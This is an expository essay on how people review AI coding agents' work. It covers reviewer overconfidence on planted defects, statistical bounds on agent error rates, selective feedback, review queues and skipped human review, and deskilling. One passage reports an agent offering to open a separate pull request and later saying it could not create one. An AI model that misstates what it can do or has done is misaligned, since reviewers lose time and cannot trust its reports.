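The request should appear in the engineer's own words because agents lose context too. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma et al., 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 programming tasks, with and without interruptions to work on other unfinished tasks. The interruptions lowered the share of tasks the agents solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Agents sometimes confused one task's requirements with another's, so an agent's restatement of the goal may not match what the engineer asked for.

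The list of changes should start from the version the engineer last examined. If she read the code at ten o'clock and only glanced at the status at eleven, a list that starts at eleven would leave out an hour of changes she hasn't read. The list should also include other people's changes, especially if the work has waited in a queue for days.

Assumptions and failed searches should have their own entries because they are easy to miss in a list of actions. An entry such as "Child's price not found, so estimated" would have exposed the guess in the aquarium task. One participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other summaries sounded more confident than was justified. If the agent made forty decisions, a list of them all would again be too long, so the page could start with those that affect what customers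 receive and link to the rest.

Links alone may not be enough for people to catch wrong answers. The final Microsoft interface had requirements, assumptions and links, and people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. It might help to reserve ticks for requirements that someone has checked independently and label the others as the agent's own claims, but that study did not test this.

Links to evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account would also help, just as looking in the cart would have settled the question of the missing pizza item. For the billing fix, a program could apply the new rule to last year's invoices and list every one it would have dropped. The café chain would appear about 50 times, once for nearly every Monday, so even a colleague who had never heard of it would have reason to ask why.

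## Whether reviewers know how much they have missed

A list of the invoices that the new rule would have dropped helps only if someone opens it, and an engineer who feels sure of the fix may not. She may feel sure even when she is wrong, as the Chicago interns and the people who used Microsoft's checklist interface did.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by asking people to put a probability on each judgment. They then group the judgments by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. Suppose the engineer put a probability on each of 200 approvals, and someone later established which changes were sound.

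| Stated confidence | Approvals | Sound changes | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Her average confidence is 83.5% and her accuracy is 74.5%, so she is overconfident by nine percentage points. Most of the excess comes from the hundred approvals she felt surest about, where she would have expected five bad changes and there were 20.

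A reviewer's confidence is still somewhat informative, because she is right more often when she feels surer. Psychologists call this discrimination. A reviewer who said she was 75% confident every time and was right 75% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and her ratings wouldn't help anyone choose which approvals to reopen.

Filling in the "sound changes" column requires finding the silent defects, so researchers usually plant errors or use material whose faults they already know. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are computer-testable statements about what a program should do. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-English explanations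 did not help overall.

### Planted defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem with a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much checking. Some had done it deliberately because they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. Others noticed only afterwards that they had done it. One of them said that finding the AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Some described approving commands and asking for fixes while paying attention only to whether the end result worked.

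The main study had 36 participants, mostly programmers with intermediate Python skills. Each completed six short tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and in two it had an obvious fault that made the tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task they rated, out of five, how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it.

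The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Of the 43 they left in the code, they gave 34 a confidence rating of four or five.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Record attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report equipment status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
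| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were most confident on the charges task, which had the highest success rate, but least confident on the tags task, which had the second highest. Within each half of the study, their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for defects they fixed than for those they missed.

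A rating of four out of five doesn't mean 80%, so these figures show poor discrimination but not the size of the overconfidence. High confidence might even be justified in a reviewer's ordinary work. If 2% of an agent's changes had silent defects and the reviewer missed 61% of them, only about 1.2% of her approvals would be wrong. Feeling 95% sure of each approval would then be too cautious, although she would feel just as sure of the wrong ones as of the right ones.

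### Checks that could not find the defect

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the fault. In the charges task, they could rerun the supplied example or test a cancelled charge without learning anything about refunds. Testing an approved charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should be zero.

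Of the 43 missed defects, there were six where participants ran only the required tests and 23 where they added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases they tested a real risk, but the wrong one. In another five they produced output that revealed the defect but misread it. In the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. So in about two thirds of the misses, nobody tested a specific way the code might break a requirement. The engineer would make the same mistake if she reran the billing tests and asked the agent whether it was sure, instead of testing two equal orders on one day.

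Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone on repairs. They also rated themselves more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 compared with 3.49). The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" may therefore be a better question for a reviewer than "How sure are you?" But people who have just found a defect have a reason to call themselves thorough, so a better test would ask them before they knew whether they had found one. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

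Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues add that the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Yet *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported struggling the most to review agents' output. They may know that they find reviewing hard in general without feeling any less sure about the particular code they are reviewing.

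### Scrutiny after a visible failure

Several participants said they became more suspicious after seeing the agent fail. Overall this didn't help, since participants caught 39% of silent defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% after. Timing may have mattered, because they fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

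This large drop remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one uneventful task may be enough to cancel the effect of a warning, and an engineer might see several such tasks between a visible failure and the next silent defect.

All participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks tested something relevant, and they interpreted the evidence better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they got better at finding defects but not at recognising when they had missed one. Practice could explain the improvement as well as seeing the results could, because every participant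 saw them.

### What 30 clean reviews show

If the engineer's confidence in a single review is a poor guide, she could look at the agent's record instead. Suppose she has reviewed 30 of its changes and found nothing wrong.

Call the agent's true error rate p, and assume for now that she catches every error. The chance that one change is clean is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with her record, we set that chance to 5%:

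(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983, says that if no errors turn up in a number of reviews, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about three divided by that number. For 30 reviews the bound is 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation. An agent that gets nearly one change in ten wrong will still produce 30 clean changes in a row about one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

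The engineer doesn't catch every error, however. If she catches a share d of them, the chance that she finds a problem in any one change is only d × p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If d is one half, her 30 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to 19%. If d is 39%, the success rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, the bound rises to about 24%.

| Reviews with nothing found | Time needed at one review a week | Bound if she catches every error | Bound if she catches half |
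|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 7 months | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 2 years | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 6 years | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Only changes that she has reviewed count towards n. If the agent made 400 changes in those seven months and she reviewed 30, n is 30, however smoothly the work seemed to go.

Mistaking the upper bound for an estimate of the error rate can lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Comparing agents by their bounds is also misleading. An agent with ten clean reviews has a bound of 26% and one with a hundred has a bound of 3%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of reviews.

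Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that "it is better to be candid than conservative". They recommend a Bayesian approach, in which the engineer starts with a range of plausible error rates, called a prior, and updates it with her reviews. Priors meant to assume nothing can mislead her, because there are several and they give different estimates. After 30 clean reviews, her average estimate is 3.1% if she began by treating all error rates as equally likely, but 1.6% if she began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice. Winkler and colleagues would have her base her prior on what she knows, such as how often similar agents fail on billing code.

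### An old record and a new model

The rule of three also requires independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. Thirty changes that all depend on the agent's understanding of one file are not independent, because a single misunderstanding could spoil all of them. The probability of an error can also change when the agent's developer updates the underlying model.

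Suppose an update arrives after the engineer's 30th clean review, and she finds nothing wrong in the next ten. If she assumes the new model makes mistakes as often as the old one, she can count all 40 reviews, and the bound falls to 7%. If she counts only the ten reviews of the new model, the bound rises to 26%, or 52% if she catches half of the errors. Ignoring the old reviews is probably too harsh. She could instead count the 30 old reviews as ten, which gives a bound of 14%. But that discount is a guess about how similar the two models are, and she can't use the old reviews to check it.

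*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) uses large losses at the carmaker Chrysler to illustrate the difficulty of telling bad luck from a real shift. Someone who thinks the business is basically unchanged should expect profits to return towards their average, whereas someone who thinks management is getting worse should expect even bigger losses. The engineer faces the same choice if she finds a bad change soon after a model update. It may be an unlucky result from an agent as good as before, or the first sign that the new model handles invoices differently.

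Model updates are a particular problem for occasional reviewers. If the model changes every two months, someone who reviews one change a week will see about eight from each version. Even if all eight are clean and she never misses an error, the bound is 31%. A colleague who reviews one change each working day would see about 40, and the bound would be 7% under the same conditions. The weekly reviewer could work with agents for years without collecting enough evidence about any one version. Her record could also stop applying without an update if she gave the agent harder tasks.

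### Errors that never come to light

The engineer may hear about some errors after approving a change. Suppose ten of the 100 changes she has approved are faulty. Three crash the program or prompt angry emails, so she learns about them within days. The other seven cause no crash or complaint, like the café chain's missing bill, which the chain has little reason to report. From what she has heard, the agent was right 97 times out of 100, but the true figure is 90.

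Psychologists call this selective feedback. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of an employer, who can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. According to *Why don't they learn*, managers stay confident in their hiring skills because they probably count every rejection as correct. A reviewer who counts an approval as correct whenever no problem surfaces will have a similarly flattering record.

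Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, perhaps because of the service, and he concludes that he is a good judge. To find out, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and risk losing money. The engineer is in a similar position if she closely reads only the changes that look suspicious. When she finds errors there, she feels that she knows where to look, but she has learned nothing about the changes that looked fine. She would have to read some of those closely too, usually for no visible reward.

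Selective feedback doesn't always do harm. *Constructivist Coding* reports an experiment in which people who learned a simple decision task from selective feedback performed no worse for it. They seemed to use their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they hadn't seen. So the harm depends on what the engineer assumes about the approvals she never hears about again. She can treat them as unknown if she knows that agents leave silent defects, but she is likely to count them as successes if she has only ever encountered visible failures.

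People who get complete and regular feedback can be very well calibrated. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, even when the forecast seemed safe. An engineer gets no comparable feedback after most approvals.

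### Trust with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

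In the third experiment, the last conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, it persuaded 67% of those with a previously reliable adviser and 21% of those with an unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These students didn't know that the unreliable adviser had given four wrong answers in a row, so its errors did not detectably make it less persuasive.

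In two earlier experiments, which used questions that students felt unsure about, an adviser that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students who received feedback and 89% of those who did not. Students' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the adviser proved itself.

The 67% is also a warning to people who do get good feedback, because a long record of real success makes a rare error harder to catch. Those students had sensibly learned to rely on an accurate adviser, and most of them then gave up a correct answer the one time the adviser was wrong.

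These results may not apply to reviewers, because the researchers had told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, and the students got their feedback at once or not at all. The experiments can't show what happens when a reviewer learns the truth about only one approval in ten, and three months late. Direct evidence on that is scarce. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which gave participants any feedback on outcomes.

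*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback on outcomes tended to raise trust over time but lower it after a bad result. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people working with an overconfident AI adjusted their basic trust more after seeing it make a mistake than after seeing it succeed, with estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29 respectively. This sensitivity to mistakes should protect people only when they notice the mistake, because they count an unnoticed defect as a success.

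Even accurate feedback may not change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three failures: people's stated beliefs may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the AI. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues shows signs of the third failure. Students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, people's checks improved while their confidence stayed the same. A team that only surveys its reviewers about trust could therefore misjudge how well they check.

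### When it makes sense to check less

None of this means that people should keep checking everything. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains an error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of checking. Suppose an error is 2% likely, a check catches half of errors, and 15 minutes of the engineer's time costs $20. If a mistake in an internal report would cost $100, checking it saves $1 on average, so she should skip it. If a billing error would cost $10,000, the check saves $100 and is well worth making. But if she had good evidence that the agent's error rate on billing code was 0.2%, that check would save only $10, and she could reasonably skip it too.

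A reviewer who checks less after many successes may be responding sensibly to evidence. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often described their behaviour this way, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes". The Decoder reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users, and they may also have good reasons.

Complacency means checking less than the situation warrants, so a low rate of checking isn't enough to diagnose it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention and comparing it with what people did. In that model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, yet people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less well. The inequality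 above gives a different answer because it includes p, so judging a reviewer fairly depends on having the right model of the job.

People in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at four or five for 79% of the defects they missed. Low stakes can explain why they didn't look very hard, but not why they were so confident. An engineer who skips a check to save time should know that she has skipped it, and feel less sure of the result.

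How strongly reviewers react to a success matters too. Suppose an agent has visibly failed one of three tasks. If the reviewer initially considered all error rates equally likely, she should now put the chance of failure at 40%, and one more correct task should lower that to 33%. If larger studies confirm that detection falls from 50% to 9% after a single correct task, that drop would be far larger than the evidence justified.

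An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving reviewers agents of known reliability, varying the harm a missed error would cause, and announcing a model update partway through. Rational reviewers would keep checking high-stakes work and check more after the update, while complacent ones would keep skimming everything. Even without knowing how many silent defects its reviewers had missed, a team could look for the same signs in its own records by comparing how long people spend reviewing billing changes and minor ones, and checking whether either time rises after an update.

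## Waiting for review in software teams

Most software teams can look up how long a review took, but the figure usually includes a lot of waiting. If the agent submits its billing fix on Monday morning and a colleague approves it on Thursday morning after six minutes of reading, the record shows a three-day review. The team still loses context during the wait.

### The life of a pull request

A person or an agent opens a pull request. Automatic tests run, and then the request waits for a reviewer. The reviewer may approve it straight away or ask for changes. If changes are needed, the author or the agent responds, and the request waits for the reviewer to come back. The pull request ends when someone merges it, which adds the change to the project, or closes it without merging.

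The first wait runs from the opening of a pull request to its first human review, and the second from that review to merging or closure. The second includes every later round of questions and answers, as well as any delay between approval and merging, so reviewers may spend very little of it reading.

The time between opening a pull request and its first review is easy to mismeasure. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that the median first AI review came 1.2 minutes after opening when one AI product reviewed another's work, and 4.7 minutes when it reviewed its own. A team that counts these as first reviews will record waits of minutes, even if no person looks at the requests for days. Teams can also overestimate the wait. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, points out that a request may not be ready for review when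 it opens, so the measured time can include time spent writing the code.

### What a wait costs each side

By Thursday the engineer is working on something else. If her colleague asks why the rule uses a 24-hour limit, she has to stop that work and return to the billing fix, which involves a resumption lag. Even then, she may not know the answer, because the agent chose the limit.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners and found them willing to review AI-written code if it came with a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain it. The researchers call the lack of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the missing work. Waiting for review probably makes that work harder, since the person who launched the agent remembers less of what she asked for and why.

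The project also changes while the request is open. Two changes conflict when they alter the same lines in different ways, and someone then has to decide how to combine them. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports a conflict rate of about 31% among agent-written requests that researchers had replayed against the changing projects. That figure doesn't show how many conflicts a faster review would have avoided. But *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) notes that slow reviews involving several teams often force authors to rebase, or reapply their changes to a newer version of the project, which leads to rework. A reviewer who read the request before the rebase may have to read parts of it again.

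Conflicts at least produce a warning, but an agent's change can also become wrong without one. Suppose that on Tuesday another engineer lets customers pay in two equal instalments, with both invoices going out on the same day. She doesn't touch the lines that the agent changed, so there is no conflict, but the agent's rule will now drop the second instalment. A colleague who reads only the agent's changes on Thursday is unlikely to notice the problem, which didn't exist on Monday because there were no instalments yet.

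### A queue with one reviewer

Waits can grow much faster than the amount of work. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 requests a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. With 4.75 arrivals a day, T is 1/5.25, or about 0.19 days. With 9.5 arrivals, it is 1/0.5, or 2 days. The number of requests has doubled and the time has gone up more than tenfold.

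| Requests arriving per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per request | Average number waiting or under review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.75 | 47.5% | 0.19 days | 0.9 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average in every row, so the rest of the time is waiting. At 4.75 requests a day, the reviewer is free more than half the time and soon catches up after a busy morning. At 9.5, she has almost no free time, and a backlog from one busy morning can last for days. At 10 or more requests a day, the average wait keeps growing.

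The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that a single reviewer takes requests in order, starts whenever one is waiting and finishes each in one go, and that nobody withdraws a request. Most of these assumptions fail for real reviewers. The engineer is in meetings for part of the day, so a request can wait for hours even when it is the only one. People may also read faster when the queue is long, which shortens the wait but risks a worse review.

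If requests take two days on average in this model, half take less than 1.4 days and a tenth take more than 4.6, about 3.3 times the median. Real waits can be much more uneven. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined merged requests in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. In the most recent period, the median request took 1.04 days from opening to merging, but a tenth took more than 16.8 days, about 16 times the median. Random arrivals at a single queue can't easily explain that ratio. The study suggests that routine changes merge quickly while major ones need long discussion. A team that tracks only its median would miss how long the major changes take.

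The queue also shows why teams are tempted to let some changes skip human review. If the overloaded reviewer could send a third of her 9.5 daily requests elsewhere, the rest would take about 0.27 days on average instead of 2.

### Google and Meta

Large companies were trying to keep these waits short well before agents began opening requests. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied Google using interviews, a survey and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to the passage quoted in Graphite's *how google does code review*, developers waited a median of less than an hour for first feedback on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. The whole review process took a median of under four hours. The median reviewer handled four changes a week, so few reviewers can have been near the overloaded end of the table above.

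*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) quotes guidelines from Google and the open-source browser project Chromium. Under both, reviewers should respond within 24 hours, not counting days off. Meta (2022) described its efforts to shorten waits, reasoning that people get less done when reviews take longer. At that time, every change at Meta had to be reviewed "without exception".

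*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes at Meta were growing in number and size, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta had built a system called RADAR to review low-risk changes automatically, and it had handled more than 535,000 of them. Their median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. This may be partly because low-risk changes are easier to review. The paper also reports that the median time to close fell by over 330%, but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

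### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

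Total requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, as in the queue example.

To find out where the delay arose, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled requests with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They report the differences in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of the time. A difference of b log points multiplies the time by about eᵇ, so 0.140 means about 15% longer and 0.181 about 20% longer.

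| Phase | Whole period | After the mandate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First saved code to opening | −0.042 (−4%) | −0.028 (−3%) |
| Opening to first human review | 0.112 (+12%) | 0.139 (+15%) |
| First human review to merging or closure | 0.140 (+15%) | 0.181 (+20%) |
| All phases together | 0.154 (+17%) | 0.202 (+22%) |

The percentages are approximate, especially for short times, because the researchers added one to each time before taking its logarithm. He and colleagues conclude that most of the extra delay comes after the first human review. But the first wait grew almost as much as the second in percentage terms, and the percentages alone don't show which wait added more hours.

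AI-labelled requests did not go through more rounds of revision, but they attracted about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues interpret this as more engagement by reviewers, not more rework by authors. Nobody may have been looking at the request for part of the second wait, since the records don't show whether a developer spent a day thinking about a reply or working on something else. The comparison also can't prove that AI caused the delay, because developers may have used it for changes that were harder to review for reasons other than size.

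The company coped mostly by shifting review from people to AI. The share of requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

Despite this, the share of requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are much weaker evidence about silent defects, which may never prompt a revert or a fix.

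### Quick merges in open source

Data from open-source projects seem to show the opposite. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones in every month they studied. In May 2025 the median time to merge was roughly 20 minutes for agents' requests and five hours for people's. By early 2026 it had risen to two or three hours for agents' requests and about eight hours for people's.

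Many of the early requests show no sign of a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 agent-written requests in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61%. Of the other 12,975, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and 4,034 had reviews from both. (The paper's text puts the last group at 40% of reviewed requests, but the counts make it 31%.)

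Someone may have read a request even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues counted requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved them silently. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of all requests were approved silently, so this choice could greatly affect the share counted as unreviewed. The choice of projects also affects the result. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare both kinds of request, people took part in reviewing 30% of agent-written requests and 31% of human-written ones.

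It also matters whose account opens the request. Some agents, including Copilot and Devin, have their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) separated requests by account type. The table shows their figures for merged requests, combining contributors who had different amounts of earlier code in the project.

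| Merged requests | Number | No feedback from a person other than the author | Average time to merge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, with its own account | 4,751 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Agent, through a developer's account | 19,263 | 79% | 0.4 days |
| Human-written | 140,042 | 20% | 3.1 days |

Requests from agents with their own accounts took about as long as human-written ones and nearly always got human feedback. Part of the contrast with the second row comes from who counts as the author. An engineer who comments on a request counts as a person giving feedback if she launched Copilot, but as the author if she launched Claude Code. She may also have reviewed Claude Code's work on her own computer before opening the request, then merged it a minute later. The record would show almost no wait and no review.

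The 61% figure is also dated, because it covers requests opened up to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. They counted reviews by the person who launched the agent, and for many requests nobody else took part.

### Faster at the median, slower under review

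Agent-written pull requests can have a shorter median merge time than human-written ones and still take longer when someone reviews them. Suppose a project receives 100 requests from agents and 100 from people. It merges 60 of the agents' requests and 20 of the people's within five minutes, without review. Someone reviews the rest, which take 12 hours to merge if an agent wrote them and 10 hours if a person did. The median is then at most five minutes for agents' requests and 10 hours for people's, even though reviewed requests take 20% longer when an agent wrote them.

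Russo examined the same 33,596 open-source requests as Duma and colleagues and found that 57.7% of those merged were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The overall median therefore mostly describes requests that hardly waited for anyone.

In the company, by contrast, AI-labelled requests were about as likely as others to get a human review after He and colleagues adjusted for author, month and size. Quick merges without review therefore couldn't make the AI-labelled requests look faster in that comparison. The two sets of results measure different things, and the company's are more useful to a reviewer who wants to know how long her own queue will be.

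The same effect appears in the company's own records over time. The 90th-percentile wait for merged requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests that a person commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. Waits became shorter overall because more requests skipped detailed human review, which was still slower than before the increase.

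Reviews of AI-written code also involve slightly more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied comment threads attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. People exchanged 11.8% more comments, counted as "rounds", when they reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. Threads on human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five threads. This fits the 9% rise in comments at the company. It doesn't contradict the finding that rounds of revision stayed flat, because a round in this study is a comment, not a revision.

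Some of the extra comments accomplished little. In one thread, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer later asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. An agent can answer within minutes, but an occasional reviewer may not see the answer until the next day, so even one pointless exchange can add a day's wait and make the reviewer return again to a task they only half remember.

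### Whether waiting makes reviews worse

Reviewers probably catch less after a long wait, because the author has forgotten some of the work and the project has changed. Direct evidence for this is hard to find. Most studies measure how long reviews take without testing whether the same reviewer would have found more defects by starting sooner.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, and found that reviews that took longer were more likely to have caught the defect. This doesn't show that waiting helps, because the total time includes both reading and waiting. Finding a defect also lengthens a review, since the author has to fix it and the reviewer has to look again.

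*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which files that later proved defective had been checked at a faster rate, with fewer people involved in their reviews. That is evidence against hurried reading, which can happen after a wait of any length. A shorter wait doesn't guarantee a better review either. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that sending a change to a whole group gets it reviewed twice as fast as sending it to particular people, but with lower quality.

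*Nudge* (2020) describes a tool that prompts people to deal with overdue pull requests. The tool's developers argued that the prompts did not affect quality, because people did the same work sooner. They acknowledged that people might rush after a reminder, or might do better work because they switched tasks less often, and they left a rigorous test to future work.

Such a test would be feasible at a large company. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes three randomised trials that Meta's code review team ran on ways to choose reviewers. A company could choose at random which finished requests to show to reviewers at once and which to hold for two days, then count the defects that reviewers missed in each group. It would have to keep the reviewers' workload the same for both groups, because a long queue can harm reviews by putting reviewers under pressure as well as by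 causing delay.

There is more evidence that pressure does harm. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour, and that time pressure makes them more likely to miss defects or approve changes without a proper look. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of requests per reviewer doubled. Reading them all at the old pace would have taken each reviewer roughly three and a half times as long. Instead, the median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

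## What happens to skill when people review more than they do

A developer who approves agents' changes all day sees plenty of code but writes little. People often call the possible result "deskilling", a word that covers several problems. The engineer in the billing case wrote invoice code for years and could lose that skill. A junior colleague who joined after the agents arrived may never acquire it. Either could also be good at writing billing code but poor at finding faults in someone else's, since reviewing is partly a separate skill.

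These problems need different remedies. An hour of practice a week might maintain the engineer's skill, but it would be far too little to teach the junior colleague the job. Writing more code also won't necessarily make either of them better at reviewing.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about losing skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch lose the skill they need to take over, because without practice their movements get clumsier and they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than doing the job on an ordinary day.

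Better automation makes the problem worse, because a machine that rarely fails gives the operator even less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Bainbridge also warned that the loss of skill could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors can't. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people least often have to step in, may need the most investment in training.

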